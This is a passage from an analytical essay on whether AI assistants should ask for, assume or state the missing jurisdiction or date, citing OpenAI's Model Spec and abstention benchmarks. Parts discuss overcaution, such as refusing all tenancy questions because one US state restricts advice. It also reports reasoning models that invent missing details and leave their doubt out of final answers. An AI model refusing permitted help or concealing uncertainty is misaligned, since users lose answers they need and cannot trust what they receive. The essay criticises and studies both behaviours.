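| Stated assumption | (1−p)[(1−d)L + ds] | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Clarifying question | s | 5 | 5 |
| Conditional answer | b(n−1) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The conditional answer is now the best response in both cases, and for any loss above 5. A clarifying question becomes the worst response in the supermarket case, because the reader gets nothing from it.

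Sometimes the plausible countries all have the same rule, which lawyers sometimes call a false conflict. Assuming the wrong country would not make the answer wrong, so L is zero and the assistant can simply answer.

### What the comparison leaves out

The formulas assign the same loss to every wrong country. In the example about recording a phone call, a Briton in Dublin would lose nothing by relying on the British rule, because Irish law also generally lets people record their own calls, while a Briton in Berlin could commit a crime. A more accurate version replaces (1−p)L with the sum of each place's probability times its loss. A one-in-ten chance of Germany with a loss of 200 adds 20 to the expected loss from a silent default, which is more than the total of 15 in the parking example. An unlikely place can therefore be worth mentioning when a mistake there would be serious, which fits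 what most of the philosophers hold about stakes and assertion.

The assistant also has to estimate how likely its guess is to be right, and may do it badly. An assistant that is 95% confident in its guesses but right only 70% of the time will ask far too rarely. Developers could check this by comparing a model's guesses about users' countries with the countries those users have stated.

The average loss also doesn't show which users bear the mistakes. If an assistant always assumes the United States and is right for nine users in ten, its expected loss per answer is 0.1L, but a user in New Zealand bears the full L every time. A developer that minimises the average will serve people in small countries and recent migrants worst. To avoid that, it may reasonably let the assistant ask everyone else a few more questions.

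Users sometimes don't know the missing detail. Most people can say where they live, but few could say whether their clinic diagnoses PTSD by ICD-11 or DSM-5. Asking them would waste time, so a conditional answer is more often the better choice when the answer depends on a framework than when it depends on a place.

In an emergency, asking a question before helping can cause a harmful delay. If someone has swallowed poison and asks whom to call, asking only "Which country are you in?" could do more harm than a wrong guess, because the user may not come back to answer. The assistant should give the most likely number, say which country it is for, explain how to find the number elsewhere, and ask where the user is in the same reply.

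### OpenAI's advice to its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The advice in the 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) closely resembles the comparison above, but without numbers. According to the spec, the assistant should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the trouble a question would cause. It should first try to fill gaps from the conversation, files or a web search, and ask only if it is still uncertain. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so an assumption the user can correct may be better.

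OpenAI also preferred that the assistant "take a stab" at a task and tell the user what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear or difficult.

Two of OpenAI's examples show where it drew the line:

- A user asks for popular colleges in Rochester. The assistant should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and offer to help if the user meant a different Rochester. Asking whether they meant New York or Minnesota counts as a mistake.
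- A user asks who is on the roster of the Giants. The assistant should ask whether they mean the baseball team in San Francisco, the American football team in New York or the Japanese baseball team, or else cover them all. Giving San Francisco's players is a mistake, unless the assistant remembers that the user is a fan of that team.

The comparison between asking and assuming easily explains the Rochester example. Rochester, New York, is the larger city, and someone who wanted the other one would notice at once and lose only a few seconds. The Giants example is harder because the assistant has less reason to favour one team, but a fan would also notice the wrong team at once. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.95, stating an assumption is better than asking for any loss below 21, and the loss from reading about the wrong team is surely smaller than that.

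OpenAI may have had other reasons for rejecting the reply. It names San Francisco but doesn't invite a correction, so it falls somewhere between a silent default and a stated assumption. A full roster is also long, and scrolling past 26 irrelevant names is more of a nuisance than the formula accounts for. Even so, "Here's San Francisco's roster; tell me if you meant New York's" seems no worse than asking which team the user meant.

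Both examples concern ambiguous names. Questions that leave out a country are more dangerous, because the user may not realise that anything is missing. Someone who asks about the Giants knows which team they mean, but someone who asks how long they have to challenge a dismissal may not know that the deadline varies by country.

In one OpenAI example, a program asks the assistant to translate a piece of code and allows only code in reply. The assistant can't ask where the code will run, so it assumes a common environment and says so in a code comment. Even a very strict format usually leaves room to state an assumption this way.

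In another example, a distressed user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. The recommended reply gives 988 as the crisis line for the United States and tells people elsewhere to contact their local health services. Although the stakes are high, OpenAI didn't have the assistant ask for the country first, which fits the point about emergencies.

OpenAI had the assistant look up answers that change over time. When asked for Paraguay's population, the assistant should search the web and give an estimate with its date. Presenting the 2022 census figure as current counts as a mistake.

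### Ranking right, hedged and absent answers

The 2025 version also ranks the possible outcomes of a factual answer, from best to worst:

confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

OpenAI's ranking is sensible, but an assistant can't decide when to hedge from the ranking alone, because different scores that fit it can favor different choices. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure of an answer, and that a confident right answer scores 10 points, a hedged right one 8, no answer 0 and a hedged wrong one −2. Hedging then averages 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5 points. If a confident wrong answer scores −4, answering confidently averages 5.8 and is the better choice. If it scores −40, answering confidently averages −5 and hedging is much better.

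The choice depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. OpenAI addressed this separately, with a rule of thumb that an assistant should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and should be more cautious where a mistake could cause serious financial or physical harm.

The ranking also has no obvious place for a stated assumption that doesn't fit the user. For the user in Sydney, "21, if you're in the United States" belongs in the middle, because it has the same effect as no answer. "It's probably 21" is a hedged wrong answer to the same user and ranks lower, because "probably" only warns them that the answer may be wrong, while naming the country lets them see why.

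### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec three times since October 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

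The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories, earlier chats and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should disclose its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be expensive. For example, an agent can pay a user's bills automatically but should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed. The model should also weigh the benefit of using a remembered fact against the risk that it is out of date or that the model has misread it. If a model infers where a user lives from an old chat about a flat in Leeds, the user may have moved since or may never have lived there.

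This moves OpenAI a little closer to ruling out silent defaults, at least where the stakes are high, but the overall approach seems much the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions "philosophically and practically similar". By his account, a model facing an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can and ask for clarification when needed. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

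Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how well models complied with an earlier version, using 596 short conversations graded by a GPT-5 model. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations cover 225 points, with fewer than three for each on average, which is too few to show how well models follow the advice on assumptions and questions in particular. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the points by importance.

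### Try first or ask first?

Wang and Suresh concluded from their audit that an assistant should ask for the location or state the scope at the start. An assistant can follow that advice and still make the first attempt that OpenAI prefers, if the attempt begins by naming the place. The reply about Rochester puts "New York" in its first line and invites correction at the end.

OpenAI's advice conflicts with the audit's when the assistant attempts an answer and then adds only that it could help more if it knew more. Suppose a user asks how much holiday an employer must give. An answer that explains American law without naming it and ends with "Tell me more about your situation for a more specific answer" follows OpenAI's advice exactly. A reader in Manchester would take that last sentence to mean that the answer is correct but general, when it is wrong for them. The audit's advice is safer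 here, and following it only requires adding "In the United States".

OpenAI's 2025 version had another rule that could mislead a model about a user's location. The assistant was supposed to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and so avoid unnecessary questions. This works for goals, since nearly everyone who asks about a deposit wants it back, but there is no useful average of countries. A model that extends the rule to location will assume the user belongs to the largest group, which for questions in English may well be Americans.

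Whether an assistant should ask before answering depends on how much harm a wrong assumption could do. For a minor question, an answer that states its assumption is quicker for most users. For a serious one, the assistant can often answer and ask in the same reply, as OpenAI suggests, but the user needs to see the question early. If the reply begins with the British deadline for challenging a dismissal and asks about the country only in the fifth paragraph, a user in Berlin may have stopped reading by then. The assistant should ask at the top, or open with the shortest deadline among the likely countries, so that the user doesn't wait too long.

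A developer's instructions can override all this. OpenAI gave its advice on assumptions and questions the lowest of its five levels of authority, which developers and users can override even by implication. A company that tells the model to give only one answer, as in the audit by Wang and Suresh, rules out a conditional answer and perhaps a question too. The model can still label its answer with the jurisdiction, because "In the United States, 21" is one answer.

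### When to decline

All four formulas assume that the assistant knows the right rule for each place. Often it doesn't. Let k be the chance that it has the rule right once it knows the place, and let s again be the cost of finding the answer elsewhere. Answering costs (1−k)L on average and declining costs s, so the assistant should decline when

k < 1 − s/L

With s = 5, the assistant must be at least 50% reliable to answer when the loss is 10, and 90% reliable when it is 50. The best model scored 77.7% on regional rules in the INCLUDE-2.0 exams, which would be enough for the supermarket but not for the parking fine. The exams are probably harder than most everyday questions, and an assistant that searches an official website can do better than one working from memory.

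Assistants should still answer many serious questions, because people with serious legal problems often can't easily find the answer elsewhere. If a missed deadline would cost the user 1,000 and finding the answer elsewhere would cost 5, the assistant would need to be 99.5% reliable. But a lawyer may be expensive or have no appointment before the deadline. If s, the cost of finding the answer elsewhere, is 500, an assistant that is right more than half the time is better than none. Naming the relevant statute also makes an answer easier to check, because the user knows what to look up.

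An assistant can decline only part of a question. If it knows the rule in England but has only a vague idea of the one in Jersey, it can give the English rule, say that it doesn't reliably know Jersey's, and name the Jersey office that would know. This helps users in either place more than a refusal or a confident guess about Jersey would.

An assistant shouldn't ask a clarifying question if it would have to decline no matter how the user replied. For example, if it doesn't know the tenancy rules of any of the Channel Islands, asking which island the user lives on only raises false hopes of an answer.

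When the user can supply a missing fact, the assistant should ask for it rather than decline. In another example in the 2025 Model Spec, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI counted both "I can't answer that" and a guess that it looks like ibuprofen as mistakes. The assistant should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name of the medicine.

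### Regulated advice

An assistant may also have to hold back because only licensed professionals are allowed to give certain kinds of advice. The 2025 Model Spec directs it to give information on legal, medical and financial matters, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. If a user asks "Should I buy Acme stock?", the assistant should say that it can't give direct financial advice, mention that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks, and offer to set out the arguments for and against Acme. The Spec counts it as a mistake if the assistant only says that it isn't a financial adviser and lists some things to consider. Developers can explicitly override this default, as a law firm might for a tool that only its own lawyers use.

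The law behind such rules varies from place to place. In most US states, only licensed lawyers may practise law, and courts often treat advice on a specific person's legal problem as practice. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 restricts only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, so anyone may give general legal advice. German law restricts services that require someone to examine the legal position in an individual case. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a website that generates contracts from a questionnaire, because it assembled standard clauses without examining the customer's individual case.

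A chatbot that answers free-form questions about a user's own dispute is harder to classify than a questionnaire. Legislators wrote most of these rules with human advisers in mind, and it is far from settled how they apply to a company whose chatbot gives the advice.

Some recent measures target AI directly. In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The order required the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a human lawyer. It did not ban chatbots from discussing law. Illinois went further in August 2025, when it banned companies from offering therapy by AI and let licensed therapists use AI only for supporting tasks.

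The missing detail that determines the answer can also determine whether an assistant may give it. If an assistant refuses to discuss anyone's tenancy because one American state restricts who may give advice, it silently assumes that the state's rules apply to every user. A user in England, where no such restriction applies, is then refused an answer for no reason.

These rules seldom require an assistant to say nothing. They allow it to describe the law, as in "In Germany, an employee normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court", but not to advise on a particular case, as in "You should sue, and you'll win". A conditional answer counts as description, since it states what several laws provide and leaves the user to say which applies.

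### Why a general disclaimer doesn't help

OpenAI asked for a short disclaimer on legal, medical and financial questions, saying that the assistant isn't a professional or suggesting that the user see one. ChatGPT also shows everyone a general notice to check important facts. Neither the disclaimer nor the notice includes which country's rules the answer describes.

Suppose a tenant in Sydney asks when she will get her deposit back. The assistant answers, "Your landlord has 21 days to return it. This is not legal advice." That is California's deadline. In New South Wales, a state agency holds the deposit, and the tenant can apply to the agency for it herself. If she believes the answer, she will spend three weeks waiting for a landlord who doesn't have the money. The disclaimer doesn't alert her to the mistake, because the assistant would add the same disclaimer to a correct answer for a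 tenant in Los Angeles.

A disclaimer is also an inefficient way to prevent the loss, because it gives all users the same reason to check, including those for whom the answer was right. With p = 0.7 and L = 10, the silent default has an average loss of 3. If a disclaimer persuaded 80% of users to check elsewhere, and each check counted as a loss of 5, the average would rise to 4.6, so users would be better off ignoring the disclaimer. At L = 50, the disclaimer would lower the average loss from 15 to 7, but a stated assumption would lower it to 3.24. Naming the country puts the extra work only on users for whom the answer is wrong.

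Advice to see a lawyer is incomplete if it doesn't specify the country where the lawyer should practise. An American who works in Berlin and asks about a dismissal needs a German employment lawyer within three weeks. If the assistant tells her only to consult "a qualified attorney", she may well call one in the United States.

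## Do models ask or hold back when context is missing, and can training change that?

An assistant can follow advice about when to ask only if it notices that a detail is missing and acts on that. Su and Cardie (2026) tested these two abilities separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They used 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a collection of Google queries in which annotators had marked the ambiguous ones.

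In one test, ten models answered the questions, and GPT-5-nano checked whether each reply contained a clarifying question. In the other, the same models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives percentages for both tests when the models had no reference material.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about |
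|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes this, because human raters reward direct answers, though they didn't test this explanation.

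However, the models were worse at recognising ambiguity than the paper's title suggests. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Even for the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the gap was only about 24 percentage points. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so unnecessarily for 62% of the clear ones. These models would need to get better at recognising missing details before they should ask much more often. That seems achievable, since Zhang and Choi trained a tiny model to spot a missing date or place far more accurately.

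Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked on 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. A passage that contains one plausible answer may make the question look settled, and web search could well have the same effect.

The asking rates are a little uncertain. GPT-5-nano labeled almost none of GPT-4.1's replies as questions or refusals, but only 92% as direct answers, so the labels don't quite add up to 100%. It also had no label for replies that state an assumption, so "In the United States, 21" would have counted as a direct answer. Neither problem comes close to explaining a 75-point gap.

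### Newer models acting as agents

All ten of those models are old. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as booking systems. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks, each with a complete version and a version with a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification.

In the category where a necessary detail was missing, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both the complete and incomplete versions correctly 69% of the time, GPT-5.5 61% and Claude Opus 4.7 55%. When the agents got the complete version right, they held back on the incomplete one 71% to 76% of the time, far better than the few per cent in the older test. But a booking tool may have a required field that the request leaves blank, which probably makes the gap harder to overlook than in a chat about tenancy law.

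Across all categories, the 17 models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59% of those they shouldn't. A model that succeeded on one version of a task was no more likely to succeed on the other, so models seem unlikely to learn to hold back just by getting better at completing tasks.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. In one question, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

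The benchmark counts several kinds of reply as abstention, including "I don't know", a clarifying question, a clear caveat, and separate answers for different readings of the question. By this definition, "21 in US states, 18 in Australia" is an abstention, whereas Su and Cardie would have counted it as an answer. The main score is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained.

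On average, Qwen2.5-32B did best with 71%, followed by GPT-4o with 69%. Size hardly mattered, since Llama 3.1 scored 68% with 405 billion parameters and 66% with 8 billion. Results on underspecified questions varied widely. On medical questions with the patient's details removed, some models almost never held back.

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from.

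| Ordinary model | Reasoning version | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Recall fell by 24 points on average, while accuracy rose slightly. The reasoning models often made up the missing detail. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. On four sets of maths and science questions, allowing s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy but generally either lowered its recall or left it unchanged.

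Reasoning training may not always have such a large effect. Both models learned to reason by imitating the written reasoning of stronger models. In another family, Tülu 3, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered recall by only one or two points. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, scored 66%, close to GPT-4o's score.

A system prompt describing when to hold back raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, so they could hold back more often than they did by default. The scores come from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which matched human labels on 88% of a sample. Its instructions include the expected label for each question, which might bias its scoring.

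### Rewarding models that stop when something is missing

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, noticed that reasoning models usually mention the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on regardless. They trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to stop sooner. The reward for each attempt was

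reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Here "correct" is 1 if the model answers correctly or rightly declines, and 0 otherwise. The number of sentences in the reasoning is n, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions that information is missing. If there is no such sentence, the last term is zero.

A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 but continues to sentence 40 before correctly declining scores 0.625. If it had stopped and declined at sentence 12, it would have scored 0.92. A wrong guess that never mentions the gap scores 0.5, less than any correct decision to decline.

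After training, the models held back on more of the unanswerable questions. The average gain was 14.7% according to the paper's abstract and 17.5 percentage points according to its results section. The models' reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. The gain is more than half the size of the 24-point loss in AbstentionBench, but the two studies used different models and mixes of questions. Every prompt also warned that information might be missing, so the result doesn't show that the models would notice missing information without a warning.

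The paper's title also overstates how much the efficiency part of the reward contributes. The next table covers the three smallest models on AbstentionBench, excluding questions about matters of opinion or with false premises.

| Training | Held back on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| Efficiency reward | 77% | 72% |
| Reward for correctness only | 85% | 69% |
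| Correctness, with a penalty for length | 84% | 64% |

Models trained with the simplest reward held back the most. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on unanswerable questions and rewarding models for declining them. The efficiency reward adds shorter reasoning and steadier accuracy on questions that have an answer.

The study also tested people, who recognised unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance. Their mistakes often came from making an assumption. Tsvilodub and colleagues give the example of someone who, when asked "Who is the prime minister?", names the one in their own country. The models more often invented a missing number.

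### CIGAsk: training a model to ask useful questions

A model that holds back may still ask a question that gets it nowhere. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed a training method called CIGAsk that rewards both the decision to ask and the question itself. It works like this:

1. The model reads a question, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", along with a table that gives figures for 2018 and 2019.
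2. It either answers or asks a clarifying question.
3. If it asks, GPT-4o replies in the role of the user. GPT-4o knows that the user meant 2019, but its instructions forbid it to give any figures.
4. A frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, first with the user's reply in the conversation and then without it. The difference determines the reward for the question.
5. The model gives its final answer and earns a reward for how closely it matches the correct one.
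6. A second reward depends on whether the model should have asked at all.
7. The model makes five attempts at each question, and training strengthens whatever it did in the better ones.

The quantity in step 4 is

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

In one test, a model without this training asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user only repeated the question, and the model gave the wrong figure. A reply like that brings no reward because it doesn't make the correct answer more likely. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly. If such a reply raised the likelihood of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain would be about 1.39. CIGAsk multiplies this gain by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.42.

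The copy has to stay frozen because otherwise the score would shift as the model changed. When the researchers used the current model instead, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The second reward relies on labels that mark each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The main test was PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. The answer score runs from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer. Every row uses the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

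| Method | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

CIGAsk scored much higher than the alternatives. Part of its lead over methods that never ask is unavoidable, because a model can't find out which year the user meant without asking. But always asking gave the worst score, so the quality and timing of questions matter.

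Needless clarifying questions did increase. The model asked none after training on example conversations, but with this method it queried 26% of clear questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC questions are ambiguous, so in a typical hundred the model would query roughly 14 ambiguous questions and 22 clear ones, making most of its queries unnecessary. The same method did far better on another base model, Gemma-2-9B, which queried 81% of the ambiguous questions and only 3% of the clear ones. An earlier method on Gemma had reached 43% and 21%, though under different test conditions.

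When Li and colleagues removed the second reward, the Qwen model asked about only 17% of the ambiguous questions. When they removed the first reward instead, it still asked about 76%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. The second reward therefore has the larger effect on whether the model asks, and the first makes its questions more useful. But the penalty for not asking is the same whether a mistake would waste a minute or lose someone a court case, so this training can't teach a model to ask more readily when more is at stake.

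### Asking for the location first

*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for legal questions that has every user select a location, so it doesn't need to determine whether to ask for one. A small model then checks whether the question leaves out important facts. If it does, the system asks about them in multiple-choice form, looks up relevant laws and writes its advice.

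The evidence that this helps is weak. In a blind comparison, a hundred users rated the system's accuracy 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o and 3.7 and 3.8 for two commercial legal assistants, and 90% said they would rather use it. But people who need legal advice are poorly placed to judge its accuracy, and Yao and colleagues report no check by lawyers. They also didn't test the system without the location step, so we can't tell from the ratings how much that step contributes.

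A compulsory location menu keeps the assistant from silently assuming a jurisdiction, but it takes users a few seconds even when every country has the same rule. If the menu is for the user's own location, the assistant can still apply the wrong law, as it would for the woman in Chicago whose brother rents in Dublin.

### Do these results apply to a missing country or date?

These results apply only loosely here, because most of the tests mix questions that lack a place or date with other kinds of unclear question. Su and Cardie include time and place among their types of ambiguity. One of their examples asks when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, and the answer depends on whether the user means the United States or Britain. But they report a single figure for how often models ask for clarification across all types, and many of the other questions involve names that several people share.

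AbstentionBench includes Zhang and Choi's questions with the place names removed but leaves out their questions about time. Kirichenko and colleagues reason that a question without a date usually has several right answers, so a model needn't hold back. The same is true of a question without a country, so it is odd to treat the two differently.

CIGAsk comes closest to testing how models handle a missing date, since many of its questions don't specify a year. But the table the model is given shows figures for both years, which makes the omission easier to detect. A tenant who asks about a notice period doesn't supply a table of countries, so the model has to rely on its training to recognize that the rule varies by country.

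On general questions without a table, the CIGAsk model asked for clarification on 9.4% of a sample from NQ-Open. Zhang and Choi found that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions depend on time or place, so the model probably missed some that needed clarification. It also asked "Which year are you asking about?" when a user wanted to know who had won an Oscar "this month", although today's date would have answered that. Researchers could apply the same training to Zhang and Choi's questions about place, which already come with the intended country and the correct answer.

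Simulated users are another reason for caution, because GPT-4o, playing the user, always replies and has access to exactly what the user meant. Li and colleagues tried a much weaker model in that role, and in a check of eight cases, only one of its replies matched what the user had meant. The model trained with it asked clarifying questions for only 46% of the ambiguous questions, and its answer score fell to 0.677. Real people also misread clarifying questions, and some won't know the answer.

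### How real users react

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how 180 people reacted to an assistant. Each participant used it for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and the rest got an answer straight away. Two of the three answers each person saw broke one of the task's requirements.

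| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People liked the questions, and only 17% agreed that answering them took extra effort. This suggests two short, relevant questions annoy users less than developers might fear. But people who had answered questions checked the results less carefully and accepted more faulty ones.

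Among those who had answered questions, the effect was strongest for the topics they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. In one case, someone who had chosen to install a lock themselves might be recommended one that they could install but that would arrive a week after the deadline.

The assistant used people's replies to tailor its advice, so some of the extra trust was deserved, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of a better-fitting answer. The questions were also about preferences, and the results had no real consequences for participants.

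If the same thing happens with questions about location, asking for the country could make a wrong legal answer more convincing. A user who has just said she lives in Portugal may assume the assistant has looked up Portuguese law correctly. In the INCLUDE-2.0 exams, the best models got nearly a quarter of such rules wrong even when they knew the country. An assistant that asks should therefore check the rule more carefully afterwards and name the law it relied on. The earlier finding is also a reason to discount the high ratings for the Intelligent Legal Assistant, since its questions alone may have made users more satisfied.

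Zheng and colleagues didn't let anyone skip the questions, so their experiment can't show how many people would give up and look elsewhere rather than answer "Which country are you in?"

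## How should a conditional answer be written and graded?

Someone who ignores the question "Which country are you in?" can still use a conditional answer, provided they can quickly find their own case in it. To write one, an assistant should:

1. say what the answer depends on;
2. put the likeliest case first and say where it applies;
3. merge places where the user should do the same thing;
4. cover the remaining cases briefly;
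5. ask for the fact that would settle the matter.

### Recording a phone call

Suppose an employee writes in British English, "My boss is about to ring. Can I record the call without saying so?" A good reply would be:

> It depends on where you and your boss are. If you're both in Britain, you can generally record the call for your own use, though sharing the recording may break other rules. If either of you is in Germany or California, I'd get your boss's agreement first, because secret recording is usually a crime there. I've confirmed California's rule as of January 2026, but not the other two. Where will each of you be?

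Britain comes first because the spelling makes it the most likely place. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 makes it an offence there to intercept a call, which means making its content available to someone who isn't part of it. A person who records their own call and keeps the recording to themselves isn't intercepting it.

Section 201 of the German Criminal Code punishes unauthorised recording of someone's private words with up to three years in prison or a fine, according to a University of Kassel translation. Journalists from common law countries such as Britain are often shocked to learn this, according to Cross Channel Lawyers' *Recording phone or video calls without all-party consent is a criminal offence*. A British employee in Berlin may not know about it either.

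In California, recording a confidential call requires the consent of everyone on it. The penalty for recording without that consent is a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both, according to Public.Law's *Penal Code section 632*. The consent requirement also covers non-confidential calls on mobile and cordless phones, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. Legislators last amended section 632 in 2016, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, and Mason described the same consent rule in *Recording Conversations in California Family Law* on 5 January 2026.

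The German and Californian laws differ in their penalties and exceptions, but the employee should do the same thing under both, so one branch can cover them. The assistant asks where the employee and the boss are because the boss's location can matter too. In 2006 California's Supreme Court applied the state's rule to a firm whose staff in Georgia had recorded calls with clients in California.

A silent default would be "Yes, as long as it's for your own use." That is correct if the employee and the boss are both in Leeds, but it could lead someone in Berlin to commit a crime. An empty "it depends" would be "Recording laws vary, so check the rules where you are." This is true, but it doesn't tell the employee whether to record, or that the boss's location matters.

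The branches also need labels that the user can check. "If your boss is in Germany" is better than "if German law governs the recording" because most people can tell whether the first applies, but few can tell whether the second does. The date should be as specific as the place. An assistant with web search should look up all three rules before replying and give a date for each. If it has confirmed only one, a general "as of 2026" would wrongly imply that it had confirmed them all.

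### Can models find the missing conditions?

A model writing such an answer has to work out which facts matter and which of them the user has left out. Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov (2021) built an early test of this, *Conditional QA*, from British government web pages. UK residents saw only the headings and opening of a page, then described a situation and asked a question about it. Other workers read the whole page and wrote the answers, with any conditions that the description left open. In one example, Ann's husband has died and she asks whether she can get help with the funeral costs. The answer is yes if she is arranging a funeral in the UK, but may be no if another close relative of her husband's is in work.

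Of the 3,427 questions, 803 had at least one conditional answer. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the best model and for people, who answered a sample of 80 questions.

| | All questions, answer only | All questions, with conditions | Conditional questions, answer only | Conditional questions, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 44.4 | 35.0 | 45.2 | 4.7 |
| People | 82.6 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 48.3 |

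The best model achieved its overall score without naming any conditions. Most questions needed none, so a model that tried to name conditions lost more by adding wrong ones than it gained by finding right ones. The scoring is therefore at fault as well as the model. Sun and colleagues also found that in about a quarter of the model's mistakes, it gave only some of the correct answers, and in 14% it gave the right answer with the wrong conditions.

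These models are now very old, but a later method for the same test is still instructive. Lin, Lai and Feng (2024), in *Chain of Condition*, split the task into steps:

1. The model finds every condition on the page and notes whether the user must meet all of a group or just one.
2. It checks each condition against the user's description and marks it as met, contradicted or not mentioned.
3. A short computer program works out which of the unmentioned conditions still matter.
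4. The model writes the answer, using the results of its checks.

Suppose a benefit requires that the claimant's partner be the child's biological father or have lived with the claimant for three years. If the user has said that the partner is the father, the program drops the question about living together. Similarly, if a user must meet several conditions and has failed one, the others no longer matter. The employee with the phone has already ruled out telling the boss, so an assistant needn't cover what happens if the boss consents.

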